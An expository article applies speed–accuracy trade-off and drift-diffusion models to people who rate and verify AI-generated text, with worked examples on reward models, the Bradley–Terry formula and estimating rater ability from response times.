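# Speed–accuracy trade-off models applied to people who rate and check AI-generated text

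## Raters, verifiers and the decision to stop reading

The speed–accuracy trade-off is the finding that, for a given person and task, faster answers are less accurate. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly with brief perceptual choices such as which of two lines is longer. Their leading explanation is a family of theories called sequential-sampling models. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until a condition called the stopping rule is met, then answers. A person who stops sooner has less evidence and so makes more errors.

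People who judge the output of AI systems make similar decisions, but about text and over minutes. Raters say which of two outputs is better or give one output a score, while verifiers decide whether an output is correct or contains an error. Developers use these judgements to train and test their systems, so a hasty judgement can affect much more than the item being judged.

### The two tasks

Suppose a rater sees, side by side, two 600-word AI answers to a question about whether to repay a mortgage early. Answer A opens with a clear recommendation, while Answer B opens with two paragraphs of qualifications. Near the end, Answer A gets the early-repayment penalty wrong. The rater has to pick the better answer and can do so at any moment, even before reaching the mistake.

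*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports times for a task of nearly this size, though its purpose was to evaluate models, not to train one. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. For each pair they chose a winner on five literary qualities and then overall, with no ties allowed. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, but individual raters' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The stories averaged a little over 530 words, so the fastest rater got through a typical pair at nearly 600 words a minute, including the time to give six answers, and the slowest at about 150.

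The researchers kept the data from the fastest rater, a professional reader with a steady pace. Leaving this rater out moved the results by at most 1.9 percentage points. That is a fair defence of the averages, but it does not show how much of the stories the rater read. Raters disagreed so much, and the overall vote between the two kinds of model was so close (55.2% went to one kind), that removing a rater who had voted at random would be expected to shift the overall figure by only about one point.

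Verifiers typically read long derivations. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 verifiers marked 5,062 AI-generated proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. In one faulty proof, the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly showed that a certain sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another expression in the same variables, and that S is at least 3. It follows that 3 − S/3 is at most 2, but R1 treated it as at least 2 and concluded that the original sum was at least 2. The error is the direction of one inequality sign, and the steps around it look standard.

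Two verifiers independently marked about a tenth of these proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each verifier errs with probability p, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives a p of about 5%. The true error rate could well be higher, because experts presumably tend to miss the same subtle slips, and two verifiers who miss the same slip count as agreeing. When the verifiers disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked an error.

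### From comparisons to a reward model

People cannot rate every output that a system produces in training, so developers usually use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which output people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. Raters from a team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking supplied between six and 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons to assign a single number, the reward, to any output. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that earn a high reward.

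The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the output the rater chose, so less likely choices produce larger penalties. If the reward model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the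 average penalty small over many comparisons.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on human comparisons and a preference model, although one major provider also uses feedback from AI systems. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the text used in training.

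Preference models use a probability instead of a plain verdict mainly because people do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged identical pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that a rater picks the answer they tend to prefer with the same probability p each time. Two independent judgements then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that value of p corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. This estimate is crude because pairs differ and the raters could also answer "about the same". Raters also disagree with each other; those who worked on InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time.

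The formula does not distinguish between causes of this inconsistency. A rater may waver because the answers are equally good, the instructions are vague, or there was no time to read properly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth for similar reasons. It lists time pressure among the conditions that shape the labels, and adds that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

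### What the label leaves out

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) represent a stored comparison as two alternatives and a sign showing which one the rater preferred. The rater also decided when to stop reading, but the label does not record that decision.

The simplest trace would be the response time, measured from when the material appears to when the rater responds. It is very easy to record, but Echenique and colleagues report that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include it. Even a recorded time would be an incomplete trace, since it would be the same for a rater who spent two minutes reading both answers in full and one who spent two minutes on their opening paragraphs.

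The mortgage example shows how much can depend on when raters decide to stop reading. Suppose that 90% of raters who read to the end notice the wrong penalty and choose B. If everyone reads to the end, the fitted reward difference in B's favour is about 2.2. If half the raters stop early and choose at random, B's share falls to 70% and the difference to about 0.85. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but by a smaller margin than the careful raters' choices would justify. If A's confident opening instead leads 90% of the early stoppers to choose A, the votes split evenly and the difference disappears. With a few more of these hasty raters, the reward model would favour the answer with the mistake. These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any pool of raters who stop at different points.

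Raters have a motive to read less, because reading takes most of their time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The marking added only 9%, and the researchers attribute this to the careful reading that the choice already required.

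A rater comparing two answers might follow any of several stopping rules, such as reading both once before choosing, stopping as soon as one seems clearly better, or spending the same three minutes on every pair. A verifier's stopping rule also depends on the question. Someone who only has to say whether a proof is correct can stop at the first serious error, but someone who has to list the errors must keep reading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) draws on a project in which two or three mathematicians refereed each research-level AI proof. They found 24 errors across 16 proofs, and three of the proofs were correct. A verifier who stopped at the first error in each of the other 13 would have reached the right verdict every time but left 11 errors unreported.

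A verifier who has found no error has a harder time deciding when to stop, because no particular line of the proof marks the end of the search. Dekoninck and colleagues accepted from the start that their verifiers "cannot reasonably spend hours" on each problem. The decision to stop matters more as AI proofs improve. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) identified no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results of ten advances. Computer-checkable versions support those results, but the audit does not claim that human reviewers have independently reconstructed every informal proof.

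### Measuring accuracy apart from bias

The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of whether haste makes a verifier less accurate, because it mixes the ability to tell good proofs from bad with a tendency to favour one answer. A verifier who rejects every proof, for example, will catch every error without having that ability.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It compares how often a person says "error" when there is one with how often the same person says "error" when there is none. Each rate goes through the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and d′ is the difference:

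d′ = z(share of flawed items rejected) − z(share of sound items rejected).

Take a verifier who rejects 84% of flawed proofs and 16% of sound ones. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, d′ is 2. A more suspicious colleague rejects 93% of flawed proofs and 31% of sound ones. Here the values are about 1.5 and −0.5, and d′ is again 2. On an even mix of sound and flawed proofs the first verifier is right 84% of the time and the second 81%, but they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart. A verifier who cannot tell them apart at all has a d′ of zero, however many proofs they reject. (The calculation assumes that sound and flawed items produce impressions which follow bell curves of equal width.)

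The trade-off means that when a given person judges a given kind of item, d′ falls as they have less time. It does not imply that fast people are less accurate than slow people. An expert may be both quicker and more accurate than a novice, and both may judge an easy item quickly and correctly.

### How psychologists came to study the trade-off

Research on the speed-accuracy trade-off grew out of attempts to time mental processes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, begins its history with Hermann von Helmholtz, who measured the speed of nerve signals in the mid-nineteenth century. He stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg at two points and compared the delays before the muscle contracted. Franciscus Donders and others similarly used differences in response time between tasks to estimate the length of hidden mental steps. For a long time, though, researchers tended to measure either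 accuracy without regard to time, or speed on tasks too simple to get wrong. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied systematically with it.

Sequential sampling theory came from statistics. Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently worked out how to choose between two hypotheses when each observation takes time or money. For example, an inspector deciding whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept examines one item at a time, updates the odds after each, and stops when the odds reach a level fixed in advance. In 1960 Stone turned this procedure into a model of human choice, in which a person samples perceptual evidence and responds when it reaches a threshold, the amount of evidence that the person requires. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more accurate, because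 noise has more time to average out. The model therefore predicts both the choice and its timing. Swensson found that accuracy in a difficult discrimination task still varied with response time after probable guesses were set aside, which is evidence against a rival account that people merely mix fast guesses with slow, considered answers. Sequential sampling has since become the dominant approach.

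Echenique and colleagues point out that the drift-diffusion model, the best-known sequential-sampling model, yields the Bradley–Terry formula if one ignores response time, which formally links this work to reward models. But a shared formula for choices is not evidence that a reader of two long answers stops in the same way as an observer of two lines, not least because the reader also decides what to look at next. Which predictions of these models carry over to people who read AI-generated text and choose when to stop?

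## The drift-diffusion model of a choice and its timing

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total moves up and down between two thresholds, one for each answer, and the person gives an answer as soon as the total reaches that answer's threshold. The model grew out of Wald's procedure for choosing between two hypotheses, which the inspector of goods follows.

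### Wald's test and the sense in which it is optimal

Wald introduced this procedure as the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

Suppose a rater compares two answers one small point at a time, and each point favours the better answer with probability 0.6. A point in A's favour is then 1.5 times as likely if A is better as if B is better (0.6 against 0.4), so it multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and a point in B's favour divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the size of the lead. If A is ahead by five points, they are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, whether the score is 5–0 or 25–20.

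A rater who stops at a lead of five is right 88% of the time and looks at 19 points on average. With a lead of three the figures are 77% and eight points, and with a lead of seven they are 94% and 31 points. A rater who looked at a fixed number of points and went with the majority would need about 35 to be right 88% of the time. Stopping at a lead saves effort on pairs where one side gets ahead early.

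Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The result concerns the average, so a single decision can still take very long. It also assumes that observations are independent and that the person knows how probable each one is under either hypothesis. A rater who faces a mix of easy and hard pairs does not know these probabilities, which is one argument for thresholds that fall as the decision goes on. The proof also does not settle how large a lead in evidence to require. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, stress that the model leaves this threshold open and that the best one depends on the relative importance of speed and accuracy.

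### From a score to a drifting total

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so each observation moves the total one step up or down. Mathematicians call this a random walk. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the walk approaches a continuous, jittery path called a diffusion.

Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used this process to explain how people recognise an item they have studied. In his account, a person compares the features of a test item with those of one in memory. Each matching feature adds one to a counter, and each mismatching feature subtracts one. The comparison ends in a match if the counter reaches an upper level and in a mismatch if it falls to zero. In the mathematical model, Ratcliff replaced the counter with a diffusion process, partly because the average speed and variability of a diffusion can vary independently.

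In its simplest form, the total x starts at zero, midway between thresholds at +b and −b. Over a very short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + dW.

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds towards the better answer, and dW is random noise. The person gives the right answer if x reaches +b first and the wrong one if it reaches −b first. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so researchers have to fix one quantity. In what follows, the noise is fixed so that it alone would give x a standard deviation of √t after t seconds. The observed response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time, which includes perceiving the material and pressing the key.

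Two formulas describe the result:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(bv).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a total of x puts the odds on the answer it favours at exp(2vx), however long the total took to reach x. A person who always stops at b therefore always stops at odds of exp(2bv), and the accuracy formula restates those odds as a probability. The total rises by v per second on average, so its average value when the person answers is v times the mean decision time. That average is also b times the share of right answers minus b times the share of wrong ones, which equals b tanh(bv). Dividing by v gives the formula for mean decision time.

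### An example on the scale of reading

With time in seconds and a drift rate v of 0.1, the average accumulated evidence takes 100 seconds to equal the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. The table gives the model's accuracy and mean decision time for drift rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, where 0 represents a pair of equally good answers.

| Threshold b | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
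| 5 | 73% in 23 s | 88% in 19 s | 50% in 25 s |
| 10 | 88% in 76 s | 98% in 48 s | 50% in 100 s |
| 20 | 98% in 193 s | over 99.9% in 100 s | 50% in 400 s |

Each column shows the speed–accuracy trade-off, with diminishing returns from extra care. At v = 0.1, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 adds 53 seconds and 15 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds another 117 seconds but only 10 percentage points. Across each row, the increase in v from 0.1 to 0.2 represents an easier pair or a more able rater, and answers become both faster and more accurate.

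Under the model, as the last column shows, a rater with a fixed threshold spends longest on pairs of equal quality, where the choice matters least. With a threshold of 20, the rater takes nearly seven minutes on average to judge such a pair and is equally likely to choose either text.

Individual decisions vary widely around these averages. In most choice experiments, response times bunch towards the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, explain this geometrically. A small loss of slope delays the total's arrival at the threshold only a little when the total is climbing steeply, but a great deal when it is climbing slowly.

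With v = 0.1 and b = 10, a tenth of decisions take less than 23 seconds, half take less than 59, and the slowest tenth take more than 152. The times vary this much even though the rater's caution and the difficulty of the pairs are constant, so a rater who spends half a minute on one pair and two and a half minutes on the next has not necessarily changed standards.

### Favouring one answer from the start

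A rater may lean towards one answer before reading either, perhaps because it is longer. In the model, this rater's total starts nearer to that answer's threshold. With v still at 0.1, b still at 10 and a head start of 5 for the longer answer, the rater is right 97% of the time and takes 44 seconds on average when the longer answer is better. When the shorter answer is better, accuracy falls to 64% and the average time rises to 79 seconds.

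Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, notes that in Bayesian terms the starting point is the person's prior belief, so a head start can be sensible. The head start here corresponds to a belief that the longer answer is better in 73% of pairs. If that belief is correct, the rater is right 88% of the time overall, the same as an unbiased rater with the same threshold, but takes 53 seconds instead of 76. If length is unrelated to quality, accuracy falls to 81%.

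Bias can also affect the evidence itself, when a rater reads every sentence of one answer more generously. More care reduces the effect of a head start but does not correct this bias. In the mortgage example, suppose that Answer A's confident tone turns a drift of 0.1 towards the better Answer B into a drift of 0.05 towards A. The rater still chooses B 38% of the time with a threshold of 5, but only 12% of the time with a threshold of 20, so being more careful leads to more mistakes.

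Response times help separate the two kinds of bias. Ratcliff and McKoon explain that a change in starting point substantially shifts both the fastest and the slowest answers, while a change in drift mostly affects the slow ones.

### What happens when the times are thrown away

A preference dataset that stores choices without times retains only the accuracy formula. Let v now be positive when the evidence favours answer A. The probability that the rater chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with

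r_A − r_B = 2bv.

Echenique and colleagues take v to be the difference in value that the rater places on the two answers. A reward model then learns a reward difference equal to v multiplied by twice the threshold. With v = 0.1, thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 produce reward differences of 1, 2 and 4. The rater's opinion of the answers is the same in each case, and only the noise in the labels changes.

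If every rater used the same threshold on every item, it would scale every reward difference by the same factor and leave the ranking of outputs unchanged. Echenique and colleagues assume a common threshold in their main analysis, and compare it to assuming a common "temperature", a single setting for how random the choices are.

Unequal thresholds are a bigger problem. Hurried raters with a threshold of 5 and a strong preference of 0.2 would produce a reward difference of 2, and so would careful raters with a threshold of 20 and a weak preference of 0.05. The hurried raters would take 19 seconds on average and the careful ones just over five minutes, but the labels alone would not distinguish the two groups.

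Pooling raters does not average their thresholds either. Suppose half the raters use a threshold of 5 and half use a threshold of 20, on a pair with v = 0.1. Together they choose A 86% of the time, giving a reward difference of 1.8. A single group with the average threshold of 12.5 would give 2.5. The pooled result is lower because careful raters are already close to unanimous, so their higher threshold raises the share choosing A by less than the hasty raters' lower threshold reduces it.

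### The evidence from moving dots

The classic tests of the model use a display of flickering dots. Some dots move together to the left or right while the others jump at random, and the observer says which way the group is moving. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. Each video frame is a weak, noisy clue, so the task closely matches the model's assumptions.

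Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested six observers, including two of the researchers themselves, at coherences from 0 to 51.2%. The observers answered with an eye movement whenever they were ready. The researchers assumed that drift rate is proportional to coherence, which left three numbers to fit for each observer: a sensitivity that converts coherence into drift, a threshold and a non-decision time. These three described 11 data points well. On average, the threshold was 0.71, the non-decision time was 0.35 seconds, and each percentage point of coherence added about 0.21 to the drift rate. With those averages, the formulas give 72% correct in 0.82 seconds at 3.2% coherence, and 98% correct in 0.60 seconds at 12.8%.

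A model with adjustable parameters can often be made to fit the data, so a prediction that doesn't depend on them is a stronger test. As coherence rises, accuracy climbs from 50% to 100% and response time falls from its slowest to its fastest. The model predicts that response time reaches the middle of its range at about 3.5 times the coherence at which accuracy reaches 75%, whatever the observer's sensitivity and threshold. The observed ratio averaged 3.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The ratio would be 1 if people based each answer on a single decisive moment and made errors only by guessing. Across the paper's five experiments, the observed ratio was between 2.9 and 3.6, and it differed most clearly from 3.5 when observers judged contrast instead of motion.

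Palmer and colleagues then varied caution by asking two observers, both authors, to aim for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. The fitted threshold rose from near 0.5 to about 1.3, enough to lengthen decisions on a display with no net motion from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds. Sensitivity and non-decision time changed only slightly. At the 2-second setting, though, drift was no longer proportional to coherence. The researchers suggest that a small deviation may exist at every speed and be easier to detect in slow responses.

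Two observers who know the theory provide weak evidence about people in general. Ratcliff and McKoon ran similar experiments with students who took part for course credit, and fitted the model to the full distribution of response times, including those for errors. In their first experiment, 15 students judged 960 displays each. As coherence fell from 50% to 5%, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% and the mean response time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. Nearly all of the slowing was in the slowest responses. The cutoff for the slowest tenth rose by as much as 300 milliseconds, while the cutoff for the fastest tenth rose by less than 40. The model reproduced this pattern when only the drift rate varied with coherence.

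The researchers told another 14 students to be fast in some blocks of trials and accurate in others. The accuracy instruction lengthened the median response by 120 to 200 milliseconds but raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. A 39% higher threshold accounted for both effects. When the researchers also let non-decision time differ between the instructions, its two estimates were only 6 milliseconds apart. The instruction changed the threshold and left the other parts of the model alone, which is good evidence that the threshold measures caution.

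In a third experiment, on bias, 17 students were told which direction was likelier in each block: 75% of the displays moved left in some blocks and 75% moved right in others. They were faster and more accurate when the display moved in the likelier direction. The fitted starting point was about a third of the way from one threshold to the other in one kind of block, and nearly two thirds of the way in the other. The fitted drift rates also shifted, so the students seem to have both started closer to the expected answer and interpreted the evidence in its favour.

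Average response times in all these experiments were about two seconds at most, and usually under one. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the model only where mean response times are below about 1 to 1.5 seconds and the decision has a single stage, unlike in a reasoning task. A rater who takes 76 seconds takes at least fifty times as long. In the same units, the reading example has a threshold 14 times the dot observers' average and a drift rate 1/27 of theirs at 12.8% coherence. The dot experiments cannot establish that the equations hold at that scale, so the example shows only what the equations would imply for readers if they did.

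### Racing accumulators

A rival family of models gives each answer its own running total. Evidence for an answer raises its total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. *Winner Takes All!* (Heathcote and Matzke, 2022) describes two widely used versions. In the linear ballistic accumulator, each total climbs at a steady rate during a decision, but the rate varies from one decision to the next. In the racing diffusion model, each total climbs noisily during the decision. The drift-diffusion model is the special case in which every gain for one answer is an equal loss for the other.

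In the diffusion model, only the difference in evidence counts, so a rater takes as long to choose between two equally good answers as between two equally bad ones. In a race model, strong evidence for both answers makes both totals climb quickly, so the rater responds sooner when both are good. Race models also extend naturally to more than two options, such as picking the best of the four to nine outputs that InstructGPT's raters ranked. Krajbich reports that researchers understand the diffusion model's extension to several options less well.

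Race models also have an advantage in explaining errors. The simple diffusion model predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long, but in real data they almost never do. Ratcliff accounted for the difference by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Tillman, Van Zandt and Logan (2020), in *Sequential sampling models without random between-trial variability*, show that a race with a high enough threshold produces errors slower than correct answers without that addition, because the wrong answer's total usually climbs more slowly. Their racing diffusion model also fit the accuracy and response times in several published data sets, including some that other researchers had first explained with the diffusion model, so a good fit is weak evidence for one family over the other.

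For many purposes it hardly matters whether one uses the diffusion model or a race model, since in both a higher threshold means more caution and a higher rate means better evidence. But two of the results above do not carry over to a race of independent totals. Bogacz and colleagues show that such a race does not reduce to the diffusion model and so is not optimal in Wald's sense. Nor does it generally yield the Bradley–Terry formula, because the probability of choosing A depends on the rate at which each total climbs, not just on the difference between the two rates.

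### What evidence would mean for a rater

In the moving-dots task, the evidence is the motion in each frame, and the experimenter controls its strength. For a rater, the evidence would be anything that shifts their view of which answer is better as they read, such as a correct figure, an evasive sentence or a remembered fact that contradicts the text. The drift rate would be the average shift per second. According to Krajbich, it can combine several attributes of the options, with weights that change as attention moves. The drift rate also depends on the rater. For example, a mortgage adviser gets more evidence from a sentence about an early-repayment penalty than a reader who has never had a mortgage.

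Many comparisons have no correct answer. In those cases the accuracy formula describes consistency, which is the probability that raters choose the answer their own evidence favours on average. This is the answer they would settle on if they read and thought for long enough. A highly consistent rater can still prefer an answer that contains a mistake.

The simple model also assumes that the drift rate stays constant during a decision, which isn't true for the mortgage answers. The opening paragraphs favour Answer A, and the wrong penalty near the end favours B. Even without noise, a rater with a low threshold may choose A because everything read so far favours it. A higher threshold would help this rater mainly by keeping them reading until they reach the penalty, whereas in the dot task it helps by averaging over more evidence of the same kind.

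A verifier's evidence is even more lopsided, because one false step is enough to reject a proof, while each step that checks out adds only a little to the case for accepting it. Wald's test can in principle handle such unequal observations, because each one changes the odds by its own likelihood ratio. The drift-diffusion model instead treats evidence as a stream of small, similar increments, so it poorly describes what happens when a verifier notices that an inequality points the wrong way.

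## Telling a rater's ability from a rater's caution

The obvious way to compare raters is to give them some pairs for which the project already knows the better answer, then count their correct choices. In the drift-diffusion model, accuracy depends only on the product of drift rate and threshold, so this count mixes a rater's ability with the rater's caution. Consider three raters who judge the same kind of pair, in the units of the earlier reading example:

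| Rater | Drift rate v | Threshold b | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 19 s |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 76 s |
| C | 0.2 | 2.5 | 73% | 6 s |

Rater C gathers evidence as fast as Rater A and twice as fast as Rater B, but is the least accurate of the three because C stops sooner. C would be right 98% of the time and take 48 seconds with B's threshold, while B would be right only 62% of the time with C's. Ranking the raters by speed would put C first, but speed isn't a reliable measure of ability either, because someone who clicks at random would rank ahead of all three.

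Telling ability from caution matters when someone has to decide what to do about a weak rater. C needs to slow down, whereas B needs training or an easier subject. The difference does not matter for some other purposes, such as training a reward model. A's choices would have the same effect on the model as B's, although A needs a quarter of the time B does.

Accuracy and average response time together are not enough to separate a rater's ability from their caution, because part of the response time is non-decision time. In *When accuracy rates and mean response times lead to false conclusions*, Lerche and Voss (2020) simulated a million combinations of drift rate, threshold and non-decision time. Of these, 670 gave the same accuracy (94%) and average response time (0.55 seconds). Using one of the 670 as a reference, they found that a person who was both slower and less accurate could still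 have a higher drift rate. Such a person has a low threshold, which lowers their accuracy, and a long non-decision time, which makes their responses slow even though they decide quickly.

### Recovering the parameters from answers and times

The missing information is in how much a rater's times vary. The EZ-diffusion model, a simplified form of the drift-diffusion model, uses three measurements: the share of correct answers P, and the mean M and variance V of the response times for those answers. The earlier formula for accuracy gives P, and M is the mean decision time plus the non-decision time T. For the variance, the model predicts

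V = (b/v³) [tanh(bv) − bv / cosh²(bv)].

T does not appear in this equation because a constant delay shifts every response time equally. With three equations and three unknowns, one can solve for the parameters directly. Let L be the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), which equals 2bv. For a rater who does better than chance,

v = [L (P − ½ − L P(1 − P)) / V]^(1/4)

b = L / (2v)

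T = M − (b/v)(2P − 1).

Suppose Rater D judges 100 pairs with known answers and gets 80 right. The correct judgments take 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. V is then 900 and L is ln 4, or 1.39. The numerator in the first formula is 0.108, so the drift rate is the fourth root of 0.108/900, or 0.105. The threshold is 1.39/0.21, or 6.6. These values imply a mean decision time of 38 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds of non-decision time. The table adds two more invented raters.

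| Rater | Accuracy | Mean time | Standard deviation | v | b | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 50 s | 30 s | 0.105 | 6.6 | 12 s |
| E | 90% | 90 s | 60 s | 0.105 | 10.4 | 11 s |
| F | 80% | 50 s | 15 s | 0.148 | 4.7 | 31 s |

Rater E is ten percentage points more accurate than D but no more able. Rater F has the same accuracy and average time as D, but F's times vary less, which is the only sign that F decides in 19 seconds and spends the other 31 on something else. F could be waiting for a slow page to load or rereading the instructions before every pair, and neither calls for more training in the subject.

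The formulas return estimates even when the model doesn't describe the rater, so they can mislead badly. If D takes a ten-minute break during one of the 80 correct judgements, the standard deviation rises from 30 to 73 seconds. The estimated drift rate then falls from 0.105 to 0.067 and the threshold rises to 10, so the break makes D appear less able and more cautious. Here the estimated non-decision time is minus 35 seconds, which is impossible and so reveals the problem, but a shorter interruption might go unnoticed.

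Sampling error is a further problem. With 100 pairs, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%. Even if the spread of times were known exactly, that range would correspond to drift rates from 0.075 to 0.14.

### Fitting the whole distribution of times

Other methods use the full distribution of response times, including those for errors. A program tries many parameter values and keeps those whose predicted distributions best match the observed data. *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* (Voss, Voss and Lerche, 2015) compares three ways to measure the match.

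Maximum likelihood finds the parameters that make the observed answers and times most probable. It uses the data efficiently, and 50 judgements or fewer can be enough for a simple model, but even a few very fast guesses can badly distort the result. The chi-square method sorts the times into bins and compares the observed and predicted counts. It is less affected by stray responses but needs at least 200 judgements, and it works poorly if a person has given either response fewer than about 12 times. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method, which minimises the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, is a compromise between the two.

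When an analyst codes answers as right or wrong, the requirement of 12 responses applies to errors. A rater who is right 88% of the time makes 12 errors in 100 pairs, but one who is right 98% of the time needs 600 pairs to make that many. Voss and colleagues add that this coding assumes no bias towards either response. Coding each choice as "longer" or "shorter" would be safer for a rater who favours longer answers.

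They consider 200 judgements enough for good accuracy in most situations. A student doing moving-dots trials can provide that many in a few minutes. The median time in the short-story comparison was 5.2 minutes a pair, so 200 pairs would take more than 17 hours. The project would also need to know the right answer for every pair.

With so little data, a simpler model can work better than a more realistic one. Van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, simulated experiments with 50 to 200 judgements per person, using the full diffusion model, in which drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary from trial to trial. The simpler EZ-diffusion model detected differences between groups in drift rate and threshold more often than the full model did, even though the full model had generated the data,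 because the full model's extra parameters made its estimates less precise. Comparing groups of 10 to 50 people, as they did, is easier than judging one rater. But van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which EZ-diffusion gave biased average estimates but recovered differences between individuals well, which matters more for ranking raters.

A project with many raters can also fit the model to all their data together. Hierarchical methods do this by treating each rater's drift rate and threshold as draws from a distribution that describes the group. *An expert guide to planning experimental tasks for evidence accumulation modelling*, by Boag, Innes and colleagues, mentions these methods as a way to estimate parameters for whole groups. A rater with few checked items gets an estimate close to the group average, while one with a long record gets an estimate based mostly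 on that record. This steadies the estimates, but it also makes unusual new raters, whom the project may most want to find, look ordinary.

### Whether each parameter measures what its name suggests

If the threshold measures caution, a change in caution should change the threshold and no other parameter. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, tested the model on three students who judged whether squares of black and white pixels were bright or dark, in more than 8,000 trials each. In some blocks the students saw a message when they took longer than 0.55 seconds, and in others they saw one after their worst errors. Responses took about 0.4 seconds in the first kind of block and 0.5 to 0.9 seconds in the second. The researchers fit both by giving each student a threshold in the second kind of block that was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as in the first.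 They used the same non-decision time for both, so the fit shows that a higher threshold is enough to explain the slowing, but not whether anything else changed.

Voss, Rothermund and Voss (2004), in *Interpreting the Parameters of the Diffusion Model*, tested the model more broadly, using squares of green and orange pixels. They varied the difficulty, the participants' caution, the share of each colour and how easy it was to make the response. According to Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, each change affected the intended parameter but sometimes affected others too. More cautious participants had longer non-decision times as well as higher thresholds.

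Dutilh and colleagues then ran a blind test. They sent 17 teams of specialists the same 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions of a moving-dots task that 20 students had done. The teams had to infer whether the conditions differed in ease, caution, bias or non-decision time, and in which direction. No two teams used the same procedure. On average they were right 71% of the time, whereas a team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%. The best team scored 84% with EZ2, an extension of EZ-diffusion that allows for bias. More elaborate models did no better on average.

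The mistakes were systematic. When the organisers changed the instructions about speed and accuracy, teams using the diffusion model tended to report a change in non-decision time as well as in caution. Teams using the linear ballistic accumulator, the race model with steady climbs, tended to report a change in ease instead. Seven of the ten teams that used a diffusion model scored above 80% once their answers about non-decision time were left out.

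Whether these count as mistakes depends on how the instructions affected the students, which nobody observed directly. If being careful also slows the key press, the diffusion teams were right to report it. Under that assumption, teams using the simple diffusion model scored 83% on average and the race-model teams 56%. If being careful also improves the evidence, the race-model teams had some justification for their answers. Under that assumption, which the organisers could apply to 11 of the data sets, they scored 76%, about the same as the diffusion teams. A project should therefore be wary of an ability estimate that changes depending on which family of models it uses.

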